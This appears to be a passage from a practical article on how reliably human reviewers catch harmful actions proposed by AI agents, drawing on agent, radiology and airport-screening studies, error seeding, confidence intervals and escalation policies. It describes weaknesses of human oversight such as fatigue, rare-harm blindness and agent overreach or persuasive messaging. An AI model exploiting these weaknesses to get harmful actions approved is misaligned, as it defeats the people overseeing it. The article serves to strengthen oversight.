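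Several differences could account for this. Yan's participants only had to supervise, while the testers were also trying to finish coding work. Yan's participants read requests like "post publicly that the user is traveling" instead of shell commands. They also made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the requests were bad, so they had little chance to get used to approving. A designer should not expect busy people who see one bad request in 1,000 to catch 60% of the bad ones.

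The 60% catch rate also depends on what counts as a harmful request. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many would welcome. Without that action, the catch rate rises to 68%. Most of the overreach was mild and the money was imaginary, so people might be more careful when an agent proposes to spend their real savings.

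### Medical readers given wrong advice

Medicine offers more experiments with professionals, though most involve interpreting an image rather than authorising an action. In a landmark 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced readers and 46% among very experienced readers. All of them had first read ten X-rays on which the supposed AI was always right, which gave them a reason to trust it. The groups were small, with 11 inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and five very experienced readers, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which published the study.

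These accuracies probably understate the catch rate, because the scoring system has several categories and a radiologist could reject the AI's suggestion but still choose another wrong score. The study also didn't measure unaided reading, so some of the errors could have happened without any advice. This is unlikely to explain most of them, because accuracy was much higher when the AI's suggestion was right than when it was wrong.

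In the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues, we can count a catch whenever a radiologist recommended no further scan for a spot the AI had wrongly marked. The trainees did so in 8 of 30 readings (27%), the moderately experienced radiologists in 18 of 30 (60%) and the most experienced in 21 of 30 (70%). The overall rate was 52%. When the same radiologists read the scans without the AI, they recommended no further scan for the same spots in 64% of readings. So in more than a third of readings, they found the spot worrying enough to investigate without the AI marking it.

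A radiologist's recommendation doesn't always match what they believe. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled to follow up on the AI's marks for legal reasons even when they doubted an aneurysm was there. If reviewers at an approval step can be blamed for rejecting the AI's advice, the catch rate may be low even if they can recognise the errors.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant was assigned three of 21 examinations and decided whether each showed an injury or other abnormality. They answered first without the AI's help, then after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and again after seeing its verdict and confidence. The AI's verdict was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations.

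These examinations had only two possible answers and the AI's was wrong, so anyone who answered correctly had rejected its recommendation. Accuracy therefore equals the catch rate. When participants saw the AI's output, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% among students and from 68.6% to 64.3% among qualified radiographers.

Those figures are far higher than the 13.6% from Anthropic's testers, but they are not evidence of better judgment. A person tossing a coin would catch half of the AI's wrong verdicts and wrongly reject half of its correct ones. Participants as a whole caught 57.5% of wrong verdicts and rejected 37.4% of correct ones, which implies a d′ of only about 0.5, so they rejected the AI's verdicts often but not very selectively. The viewing conditions can't have helped, since 43% of participants used a phone and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation.

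*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both kinds of AI error. Its ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, are the ones whose detection of cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had failed to flag them. The AI also wrongly marked 14 healthy cases. Readers cleared 21% of these alone and 39% with the AI, so its false marks seem to have made them less likely to raise a false alarm. AuntMinnie describes one healthy case where the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it without the AI but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

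A newer experiment by Pesapane and colleagues found a higher catch rate. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before reading the scan. When they read the scan first, they changed a correct judgment to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

The 7% figure from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is easy to quote but unsuitable as a starting value. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right alone went wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI.

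The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those on which the AI was right, so it doesn't mean that experts catch 93% of the AI's errors. If the AI had been wrong on a quarter of the estimates, for example, the 38 would make up 27% of its errors. Even that figure would leave out the cases where the expert was wrong both times. Rosbach and colleagues compare their result with an earlier review's range of 6% to 11%, so a designer should check the denominator of those figures too.

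### What moves the rate

Experience usually helped people judge images. It helped the radiologists in the aneurysm and mammography studies, and the more experienced pathologists in Rosbach's study gave the AI's estimates less weight. However, the difference between students and qualified radiographers was small enough to be due to chance.

For *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to rate how worried they were about ten intensive-care patients. Compared with working unaided, participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI's most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. Morey and colleagues conclude from their own and others' work that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

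*Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those who received wrong advice from a language model on three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it. A designer should use the catch rate for the least experienced person who will approve recommendations alone, and should not raise it just because staff have taken a course.

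How hard a request is to judge can matter even more than who reviews it. In Yan's group that decided every action, the same people caught the airport call 12% of the time and the public post about travelling 79% of the time. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar spread among silent defects in code. An average catch rate is therefore reliable only for a similar mix of requests. If the harmful requests an organisation fears most are also the hardest to recognise, it should start from the low end of the range.

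Time pressure had a less obvious effect. Rosbach's pathologists had a ten-second countdown for half of their estimates. They went from right to wrong 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown, but their average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with it and 19 without. They also generally moved further towards the AI's estimates when time was short. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to rule out an effect on how often pathologists went from right to wrong. A countdown also differs from the pressure of a long queue, which may encourage people to skip the check.

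Experiments have produced mixed results on whether showing the AI's reasons helps reviewers catch its mistakes. In Pesapane's study, heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice. The rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0% among junior readers, while senior readers still went wrong in about one case in six, according to AuntMinnieEurope. But in the study by Rainey and colleagues, a heatmap lowered accuracy on abnormal X-rays from 66% to 58%, and in Morey's study of nurses, highlighting the relevant patient data alongside the prediction made no significant difference. It is safer not to raise a starting estimate because reviewers see explanations until those explanations have helped them catch errors in the organisation's own requests.

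The stated source of the advice seems to matter less. *Augmentation or erosion* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Studies of how people take human advice may therefore be relevant if a designer can find no closer evidence.

### Choosing a starting value

A designer should choose the study whose task is most like their own, use its figure for the weakest group of reviewers and the longest sessions they expect, and consider how often the AI was wrong. In nearly all of these studies, the AI was wrong far more often than an organisation would accept from a working system. Frequent errors keep people alert and give them reasons to distrust the AI. Radiographers' average trust in the AI, for example, fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale after only three examinations. Real consequences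 might make reviewers more careful than volunteers in an experiment, but a designer has no measurements to justify raising the estimate for this.

For the software team whose agent makes 104 harmful requests a year, a catch rate of 14% would let about 90 through, and 5% would let 99 through. Even the 60% that Yan's participants achieved would let 42 through, and the team can tolerate only one. Manual prompts therefore can't be the team's only safeguard, whichever figure fits best. No figure in the table is high enough, or close enough to the team's situation, to justify relying on them alone.

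| Task | Share of wrong advice | Catch rate or accuracy | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a coding agent's commands (Anthropic) | One command per session | 13.6% caught | Nothing at stake; false alarm rate unknown |
| The same, after 50 or more prompts | One command per session | About 5% caught | Different people from those tested early |
| Checking an agent's finished code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | One task in three had a silent defect | 45% recognised | Results varied greatly between defects |
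| Approving each action of a personal assistant (Yan) | 7 of 18 actions | 60% caught | Mild, frequent overreach in a short simulation |
| The same, when the user's own rule was "ask" | About half of prompts | 33% caught | Excludes actions already covered by "allow" or "never" |
| Scoring mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 12 of 40 | 20%, 25% and 46% accurate, from least to most experienced | Simulated AI; accuracy understates rejection |
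| Dismissing false aneurysm marks (Kim and colleagues) | Half of scans | 27%, 60% and 70% caught, from least to most experienced | Three readers per group |
| Judging limb X-rays (Rainey and colleagues) | 9 of 21 | 49% caught by students, 64% by qualified staff | Guessing would catch 50% |
| Finding cancers the AI missed (Taib and colleagues) | 14 of 60 | 39% caught | Ten readers; no prompt to review |
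| Clearing healthy breasts the AI marked (Taib and colleagues) | 14 of 60 | 39% caught | Ten readers, who cleared even fewer without the AI |

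## Measuring your own reviewers, before launch and after

A published catch rate describes other people reviewing other requests, so an organisation also has to test its own reviewers. Its approval logs can't replace this test, because the catch rate barely affects the approval rate when harmful requests are rare:

approval rate = (1 − base rate) × (1 − false alarm rate) + base rate × (1 − catch rate)

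Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers reject 3% of acceptable requests. The approval rate is 96.9% if they catch every harmful request and 97.0% if they catch none.

Agreement rates in medicine have a similar weakness. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely between studies.

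### How airports test their screeners

Real bombs in luggage are so rare that a screener's everyday results reveal little about whether they would find one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe in detail in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The system inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife at a random place in the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It typically does this to 1% to 4% of bags.

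A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had projected an item. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the projection, since the bag could also contain a real threat. If it hadn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. The system records every projected item as a hit or a miss. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a set minimum must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

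Buser and colleagues checked these scores against four years of data from one European airport, with 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. They first measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups, required 93 images per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six. The number probably rose because scores rose, and when most screeners find nearly everything, their scores no longer separate the good from the very good. Psychologists recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, which required between 159 and 324 images per screener.

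The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the auditors' items. This is the best evidence so far that the scores reflect real skill, since an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate link in one dataset and none in another.

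However, screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected items. A projection score can therefore rank screeners correctly and still overstate how much they would catch. The difficulty of the auditors' tests may explain part of the gap.

Another part may come from images that look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers tested 83 other screeners on the same images. Items lying at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, the airport's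 miss rate would rise only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

### Designing the test

An approval step can use the same method with seeded errors, which are harmless imitations of harmful requests placed among real ones. The test software holds back the agent's real request, shows the reviewer a seeded error in its place and records the reviewer's answer. It then shows the real request. The seeded error should stay out of the agent's history, or the agent may react to the rejection of something it never proposed.

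The software that executes commands must block every seeded error, even if a reviewer approves it. The team should test the block on every seeded error before reviewers see any. Each seeded command should also be harmless if the block fails, for example because it names a decoy database.

Seeded errors should be realistic and varied. Good sources are past incidents, near misses and mistakes the agent made in testing. Each error should fit the task in progress, since a command to delete a database would stand out in the middle of a documentation edit. Often the easiest method is to alter a genuine request, for instance by changing the folder it deletes.

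The test set should cover each kind of harm the organisation fears, in both obvious and disguised forms. At the airport, the odds of finding an item in the most complex covert tests were about one-eighth of those in the simplest. If reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 30% of disguised ones, they will catch 66% of the errors in a test set where 60% are obvious, but only 42% of real errors if 80% of those are disguised. The team should report the two rates separately and weight them by the mix of errors it expects.

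Reviewers should know that tests happen but not when. The seeded error has to arrive through the normal prompt, with the normal formatting and delay. It should be as likely to come late in a session as early. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, describes a study of airport screeners. When workload was high, their hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes, then declined faster. A test confined to the first few prompts would miss such a decline.

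The test should record false alarms as well as catches. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend that airports use measures of sensitivity such as d′ instead of the hit rate alone. Buser and colleagues could not, because their system gave only a total for rejected bags, many of which were correctly rejected for breaking a rule about liquids or electronics. Developers also reject requests for good reasons unrelated to safety, so a second person should look at a sample of rejected requests and decide which were acceptable.

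An alternative is to insert prepared harmless requests. Some airport systems for checked baggage show screeners pre-recorded images of whole bags, some with threats and some without. Staff can remove unrealistic images beforehand, and the harmless bags let them measure the false alarm rate. In Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), scores from such a system were reliable. Scores from cabin baggage screening, where the system projected single items into images of passengers' bags, were not, though high hit rates in the cabin data may also explain the difference.

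Airports give screeners feedback immediately. In a test before launch, it is better to wait until the session ends, because each message teaches the reviewer what the seeded errors look like. In live use, a reviewer who rejects a seeded error needs to know immediately that it was a test, or they may report an incident that never happened. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it projected nothing. A reviewer could likewise come to treat every alarming request as a test.

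**Consent and fair use.** Before the test, the organisation should tell reviewers what it will record, who will see it and what could follow from a poor result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output, but cautions that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. It also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, a developer who loses a bonus for each planted error they miss can protect it by rejecting anything unusual.

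The reliability figures are another reason not to penalise individual reviewers. If the software team with 2,000 requests a week seeds 20 errors a week among ten reviewers, each reviewer sees two a week. At the airport, a reliability of 0.8 required 159 results in the best case, which would take about 80 weeks to collect at that pace. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining, and the first two do little harm if the score was just bad luck.

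### Why seeding flatters the reviewers

If one real request in 1,000 is harmful and the team adds one seeded error per 100 requests, reviewers see about eleven times as many requests that look harmful as usual. Because of the prevalence effect, they will probably catch a larger share of them than they would without the seeded errors.

Signal detection theory can be used to estimate roughly how much seeded errors raise the catch rate. As calculated earlier, an ideal reviewer with d′ = 2 who treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm catches 44% of harmful requests at the real base rate and wrongly rejects 1.6% of acceptable ones. With the seeded errors added, the ideal criterion falls from 1.15 to −0.05, and the reviewer catches 85% and wrongly rejects 17%. Real people adjust their criterion less than the ideal reviewer does, and one who moved it half as far would catch 67%.

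The higher figure is accurate only while seeding continues, and only if reviewers can't tell seeded errors from real ones. A one-off test before launch is therefore the most misleading kind, because harm becomes rare again once the test ends. The airport's covert tests don't show how far the figure would drop, because the airport was projecting threats into about 3% of bags at the time.

Seeding less often reduces the bias but makes the test slower. At one in 1,000, the software team would collect two results a week instead of 20, and its reviewers would still see twice the usual amount of harm. The team could instead assign reviewers at random to two seeding rates. If reviewers catch 70% of seeded errors at one in 100 and 60% at one in 400, they would probably catch fewer than 60% with no seeding at all. If the false alarm rate is also higher in the one-in-100 group, those reviewers have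 probably become more willing to reject, and the difference in catch rates is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

The cautious estimate in the safety margin should use the low end of the range that a test result allows. For x catches in n seeded errors, the Wilson formula gives an approximate 95% confidence interval:

(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)) ÷ (n + 3.84)

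The 95% Wilson interval for the 143 catches in Anthropic's 1,053 sessions is (144.92 ± 21.87) ÷ 1,056.84, or 11.6% to 15.8%. Four catches in 29 is nearly the same rate, but the interval is much wider, from about 5% to 31%.

Showing that a reviewer's catch rate is high takes more seeded errors than most people expect. A reviewer who catches exactly 90% of errors has a 5.2% chance (0.9²⁸) of catching 28 in a row and a 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row. Showing a rate above 90% with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 29 seeded errors, all of them caught. If the reviewer misses one, it takes 46, with the other 45 caught.

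| Catch rate to be shown with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed with no misses | Seeded errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The smallest test is also very easy to fail. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 95% would get 29 out of 29 only 23% of the time. An organisation that expects its reviewers to be only slightly better than the target should plan a much larger test.

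A team should also choose the number of seeded errors in advance, because if it keeps adding them until it passes, it will eventually pass by luck. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses the same kind of calculation to decide how many times to run an AI on an exam question before giving the question to people.

The software team needs reviewers to catch about 99% of errors. Showing that they do would take 299 catches without a miss, or 15 weeks at 20 seeded errors a week. The team will probably have its answer much sooner. Reviewers who catch 99% of errors would miss two or more of the first 20 less than 2% of the time, so two misses that early would be strong evidence that human review alone won't meet the target.

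Perfect scores cause a separate problem when calculating d′, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A reviewer with 29 catches in 29 and no false alarms in 200 acceptable requests then has a catch rate of 29.5 ÷ 30, or 98.3%, and a false alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 201, or 0.25%, which gives a d′ of about 4.9. If the test had only 20 acceptable requests, again with no false alarms, d′ would be 4.1. A d′ based on a perfect score therefore depends partly on the size of the test, so comparing it with one from a larger or smaller test would be misleading.

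If n requests produce no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For 200 requests, that is 1.5%.

### Combining results from several reviewers

Two seeded errors per reviewer per week are too few to judge anyone separately, but treating the whole team as one person would hide real differences. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that reviewers' catch rates vary around a team average, and it moves each person's result towards that average, most strongly for those with the fewest tests. In its simplest form:

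estimated catch rate = (catches + k × team's catch rate) ÷ (seeded errors + k)

The number k is larger when reviewers are more alike, and the team estimates it from the spread of its own results. The airport's reliability figures for the first six months correspond to a k of about 40. If the software team's reviewers were that similar and caught 60% overall, a reviewer who caught five out of five would get an estimate of 64%, and one who caught 90 out of 100 would get 81%.

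Differences between reviewers also make the estimate of the team's catch rate less certain. With k = 40, 1,000 seeded errors split among ten reviewers carry about as much information about reviewers in general as 290 errors each shown to a different person. At a catch rate of 60%, the margin of error grows from 3 to almost 6 percentage points. The wider margin matters if the organisation wants to predict how future staff will perform, but much less if the same ten people will do all the reviewing.

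Seeded errors differ as well. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, research on performance tests has found that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get. A fuller model therefore has a term for each:

log-odds of a catch = team average + reviewer's effect + seeded error's effect

Standard statistical software can fit this model, but the model works only if the test includes enough different seeded errors. If every reviewer sees the same five commands, the test will measure the team's performance on those five very precisely but provide little information about how the team would do on others.

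### What to log after launch

Seeded errors test reviewers only occasionally, but between tests you can check ordinary logs for signs that something may have changed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually wears down the attention and skill it requires, and propose several signals of this. Their position paper doesn't test whether the signals predict missed errors. The table combines their proposals with the airport evidence.

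| Signal | Possible warning sign | Has anyone validated it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of seeded errors caught | It falls below the tested range | Yes, against covert tests at one airport; not yet for AI agents |
| Catches by position in the session | Late catches are rarer than early ones | Studies have measured such declines, though their size varies by task |
| Review time against complexity | Long scripts get no more time than short commands | Not as a measure of the catch rate |
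| Disagreement rate | It falls during long sessions or as requests become more complex | Not as a measure of the catch rate |
| Requests for more information | Reviewers stop asking when the stakes rise | No; new proposal |
| Agent's style as reviewers tire | Its messages become more confident or easier to skim | No; new proposal |

Changes in the unvalidated signals can have innocent explanations. Review time can fall because reviewers have learned to recognise a common script, and disagreement can fall because the agent has improved. Comparing similar cases helps, for example by tracking the time spent on scripts of similar length. Even then, the right response to a change is to seed more errors, since the logs alone can't show whether the catch rate changed.

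The team should measure how catches vary with position by comparing each reviewer's early and late results. This avoids the problem in Anthropic's study, which compared different people. The hierarchical model can include position as another term.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend audits, in which someone re-examines past decisions and compares the agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions. Audits can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to seed. But they are a slow way to estimate a catch rate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an auditor who reads 1,000 approved requests at random will find at most one on average. Auditors will find more if they concentrate on risky actions, but they must then correct for that choice when estimating a rate for all requests.

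*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for documenting how people supervise an AI system. For each kind of monitoring, the organisation records the signals, how to interpret them, how often to check them, who decides what to do and which actions they can take. Gaube, Langer and colleagues tried the template on four cases, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two people shared formal responsibility and each might leave the work to the other. The researchers did not measure whether the template helps people catch more errors, and they list evaluating the effectiveness of human oversight among the field's open problems.

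For the software team, one entry might require a weekly check of the share of seeded errors that reviewers caught over the past eight weeks, and an investigation if that share is below the lower limit from the launch test. The entry might also allow the head of engineering to suspend the agent's access to live databases.

### When to test again

The template allows specific events to trigger monitoring. A catch rate describes particular people reviewing a particular agent's requests under particular conditions, so a large change in any of these calls for a new test.

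A new model may make fewer mistakes but describe them more persuasively, and the old seeded errors may no longer resemble the mistakes it makes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* has a similar rule for exams that permit AI, where the examiner must remeasure how well the AI does alone after any change of model. New tools create new kinds of harm, and reviewers who have only judged file edits have no record on payments. Higher volume leaves less time for each request and lengthens sessions, so the team should set a limit in advance, such as the largest number of prompts per session that its test covered. New staff need their own results, since the team's average was measured on other people.

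Seeded errors also become less useful as reviewers learn to recognise them. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, but the average hit rate rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better or had learned to recognise the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. Recognition is a greater risk for a software team, because developers can tell one another about a memorable command. The team can check for it by adding a few new seeded errors of similar difficulty and comparing the catch rates for old and new errors.

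A retest has to be large enough to detect the change that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 60%, the team would need about 80 seeded errors before the change and 80 after it. At 20 a week, the second set takes four weeks. The old estimate no longer applies after the change, so the team should restrict what the new model or tool can do until the results are in.

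## Choosing which actions to send to a person

An approval policy determines which of an AI's actions need a person's approval, so it also determines the reviewers' workload. If the software team sends people all 2,000 of its agent's weekly requests, reviewing them takes about 17 hours at 30 seconds each, or 67 hours at two minutes each. If its ten reviewers can each spare one hour a week, they can spend two minutes each on only 300 requests. The escalation rate, which is the share of actions sent to a person, would then be 15%.

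Sending more approval requests takes more of reviewers' time and may also lower the share of dangerous actions they catch. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, perhaps partly because of the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long monitoring tasks. That would make it harder for a designer to decide how many requests to send, because the decision depends on the catch rate.

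### When a review is worth its cost

Most policies start with a risk score that an automated check gives each action. An action that scores below a threshold runs immediately, and any other action waits for a person. To set the threshold, the team needs to know the probability, p, that an action with a given score is harmful. It also needs the cost of a missed harm (L), of a review (R) and of wrongly rejecting an acceptable action (W):

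cost of letting the action run = p × L

cost of sending it to a person = R + p × (1 − catch rate) × L + (1 − p) × false alarm rate × W

The last two terms are the cost of the reviewer's errors. Sending the action is cheaper if:

p × catch rate × L > R + (1 − p) × false alarm rate × W

Suppose a missed harm loses the organisation 50,000 minutes of work, a review takes two minutes and a wrong rejection wastes ten. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful requests and wrongly reject 3% of acceptable ones, a review is worthwhile when p is above about one in 17,000. In the earlier example of a check with d′ = 2, about one in 5,300 of the unflagged requests was harmful, so the team should send every request for review. But if that workload lowers the catch rate to 14%, a review is worthwhile only when p is above about one in 3,000, and the unflagged requests no longer qualify. A threshold based on the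 catch rate at a lighter workload can therefore be wrong once the team adopts it and the workload rises.

An organisation that can't put a price on a harm can set a reliability target instead. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) search for the cheapest review policy that meets such a target, then test it on cases they did not use to choose it. They applied the method to 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Two of the AI models they tested, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The amount of review an AI needs depends on both how many mistakes it makes and how well the policy can pick them out. The designer also has to supply a model of the reviewers, and if that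 model is too optimistic, too little review will look sufficient.

### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning to defer. In the simplest approach, which dates back to work by Chow in 1970, the AI passes a case to a person whenever it is too uncertain. Madras and colleagues objected in 2018 that this ignores how good the person is, and proposed training the system to take both into account. The basic version counts a loss of 1 for each wrong decision, whoever makes it:

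expected loss = chance that the AI decides × chance that the AI is wrong + chance that the person decides × chance that the person is wrong

Giving each case to whichever of the system and the reviewer is more likely to be right is a poor rule for an approval step. It minimises the loss only by treating all errors as equally bad. If an action has a 10% chance of being harmful, letting it run is wrong 10% of the time, while a reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 is wrong 16% of the time. The rule would therefore let the action run without review, even if the harm would be catastrophic.

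*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system for assigning cases when some errors are worse than others and each person can take only a limited number of cases. One model estimates the correct answer to each case, and another estimates how likely each reviewer is to get it right. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work, to keep the expected harm from errors low without exceeding anyone's quota. The system can learn from records in which only one person judged each case, which is usually all an organisation has.

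Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and each of these went to one of nine simulated analysts or an AI classifier. In one scenario, missing a fraud counted about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. With each missed fraud scored as 1, errors totalled 3.4 per 100 cases with DeCCaF, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.6 when the classifier decided every case. In another of the six scenarios, DeCCaF was not clearly better than random assignment.

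Alves and colleagues warn that a system like this may give the best analyst the hardest cases, making that analyst's results look worse. They suggest also giving everyone some randomly chosen cases. The same precaution is useful at an approval step, because a catch rate measured only on the requests a policy selects may not apply to the rest.

DeCCaF limits how many cases a reviewer gets but assumes that they judge the last as well as the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. In their system, FALCON, a person's accuracy depends on n, the number of cases they have already judged in the session:

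accuracy during warm-up = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n at the peak)²

accuracy afterwards = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − n at the midpoint)))

The number k sets how steeply accuracy falls. In one of the paper's example curves, applied to a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and peaks at about 100% after five cases. It then falls to 85% after 38 cases and 73% after 60, and levels off at 70%.

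FALCON learns by trial and error when to send a case to the person, given the case itself and the number they have already judged. The designer sets a lower and an upper limit on the person's share of the work, such as 55% and 65%, and training penalises any policy that goes outside them. FALCON can therefore use the period when the person performs best for the cases where their judgement helps most.

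Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on everyday objects, colon tissue, microscope images of collagen fibres and photographs that convey emotions. Averaged over all ways of dividing the work, its accuracy was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best of four rival methods. On the everyday objects, its lead grew from 0.8 points when the simulated people hardly tired to 5.0 points when they tired quickly.

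All the people in these tests were simulated. One test used a decline measured in real mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but a computer generated the errors. The model also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session. Like the basic version, FALCON counts all errors equally, so it would need a different objective before it could run an approval step.

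### When sending more actions catches fewer harms

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires while checking a coding agent's actions. Turan labelled 125 actions, of which 42 were safe to run, 52 needed approval and 31 had to be blocked. Simple rules and a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Turan set a penalty of 1 for a needless review, 5 for running an action that needed approval, and 50 for running one that had to be blocked. With these penalties and a reviewer who never made mistakes, sending almost every action for review gave the lowest penalty.

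Turan then assumed that the reviewer is perfect up to a capacity of C reviews and less reliable after that:

reliability at review number n = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never below 0.2

With C = 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 80% of them at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the escalation rate and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the policy let them run or because the reviewer missed them.

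| Capacity (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions got through when the policy sent every action to the reviewer, and about 35 got through when it sent 64% of all actions. The actions it didn't send were mostly low-risk ones that would have tired the reviewer before more dangerous ones arrived.

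These percentages depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed instead of fitting to data from people, so they don't estimate how real reviewers behave. Turan acknowledges that the main result follows directly from this curve. The set of 125 actions is small, and Turan chose them to be difficult. Turan also labelled them alone, so other people might label them differently. Turan reports a Fleiss' κ of 0.52 for agreement about which actions are risky (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the three "reviewers" were AI personas, so this figure does not measure how much people disagree.

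The result also requires a risk score that is better than chance. If it were not, sending every action to the reviewer would still be safest, because in Turan's model an extra review never makes an earlier one worse, and even an exhausted reviewer stops 20% of dangerous actions.

The best escalation rate also depends on how common harm is. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, so a policy had to send many of them to a person. By contrast, a developer whose agent makes 100 requests a day, with one in 1,000 harmful, would be safest reviewing only about 30% of them. This holds if the risk score has d′ = 2 and the developer tires as Turan assumed with C = 25.

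| Share of requests sent | Reviews per day | Share of harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16 | 84% |
| 30% | 30 | 92% |
| 50% | 50 | 85% |
| 100% | 100 | 56% |

These catch rates are too high because Turan's reviewer starts out perfect. Suppose the developer instead catches 17% of harmful requests in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. The developer would then catch 11% of harmful requests if sent everything, and about 16% if sent 30%. A lower escalation rate still helps, but it can't compensate for reviewers who miss most harmful requests even at the start of a session.

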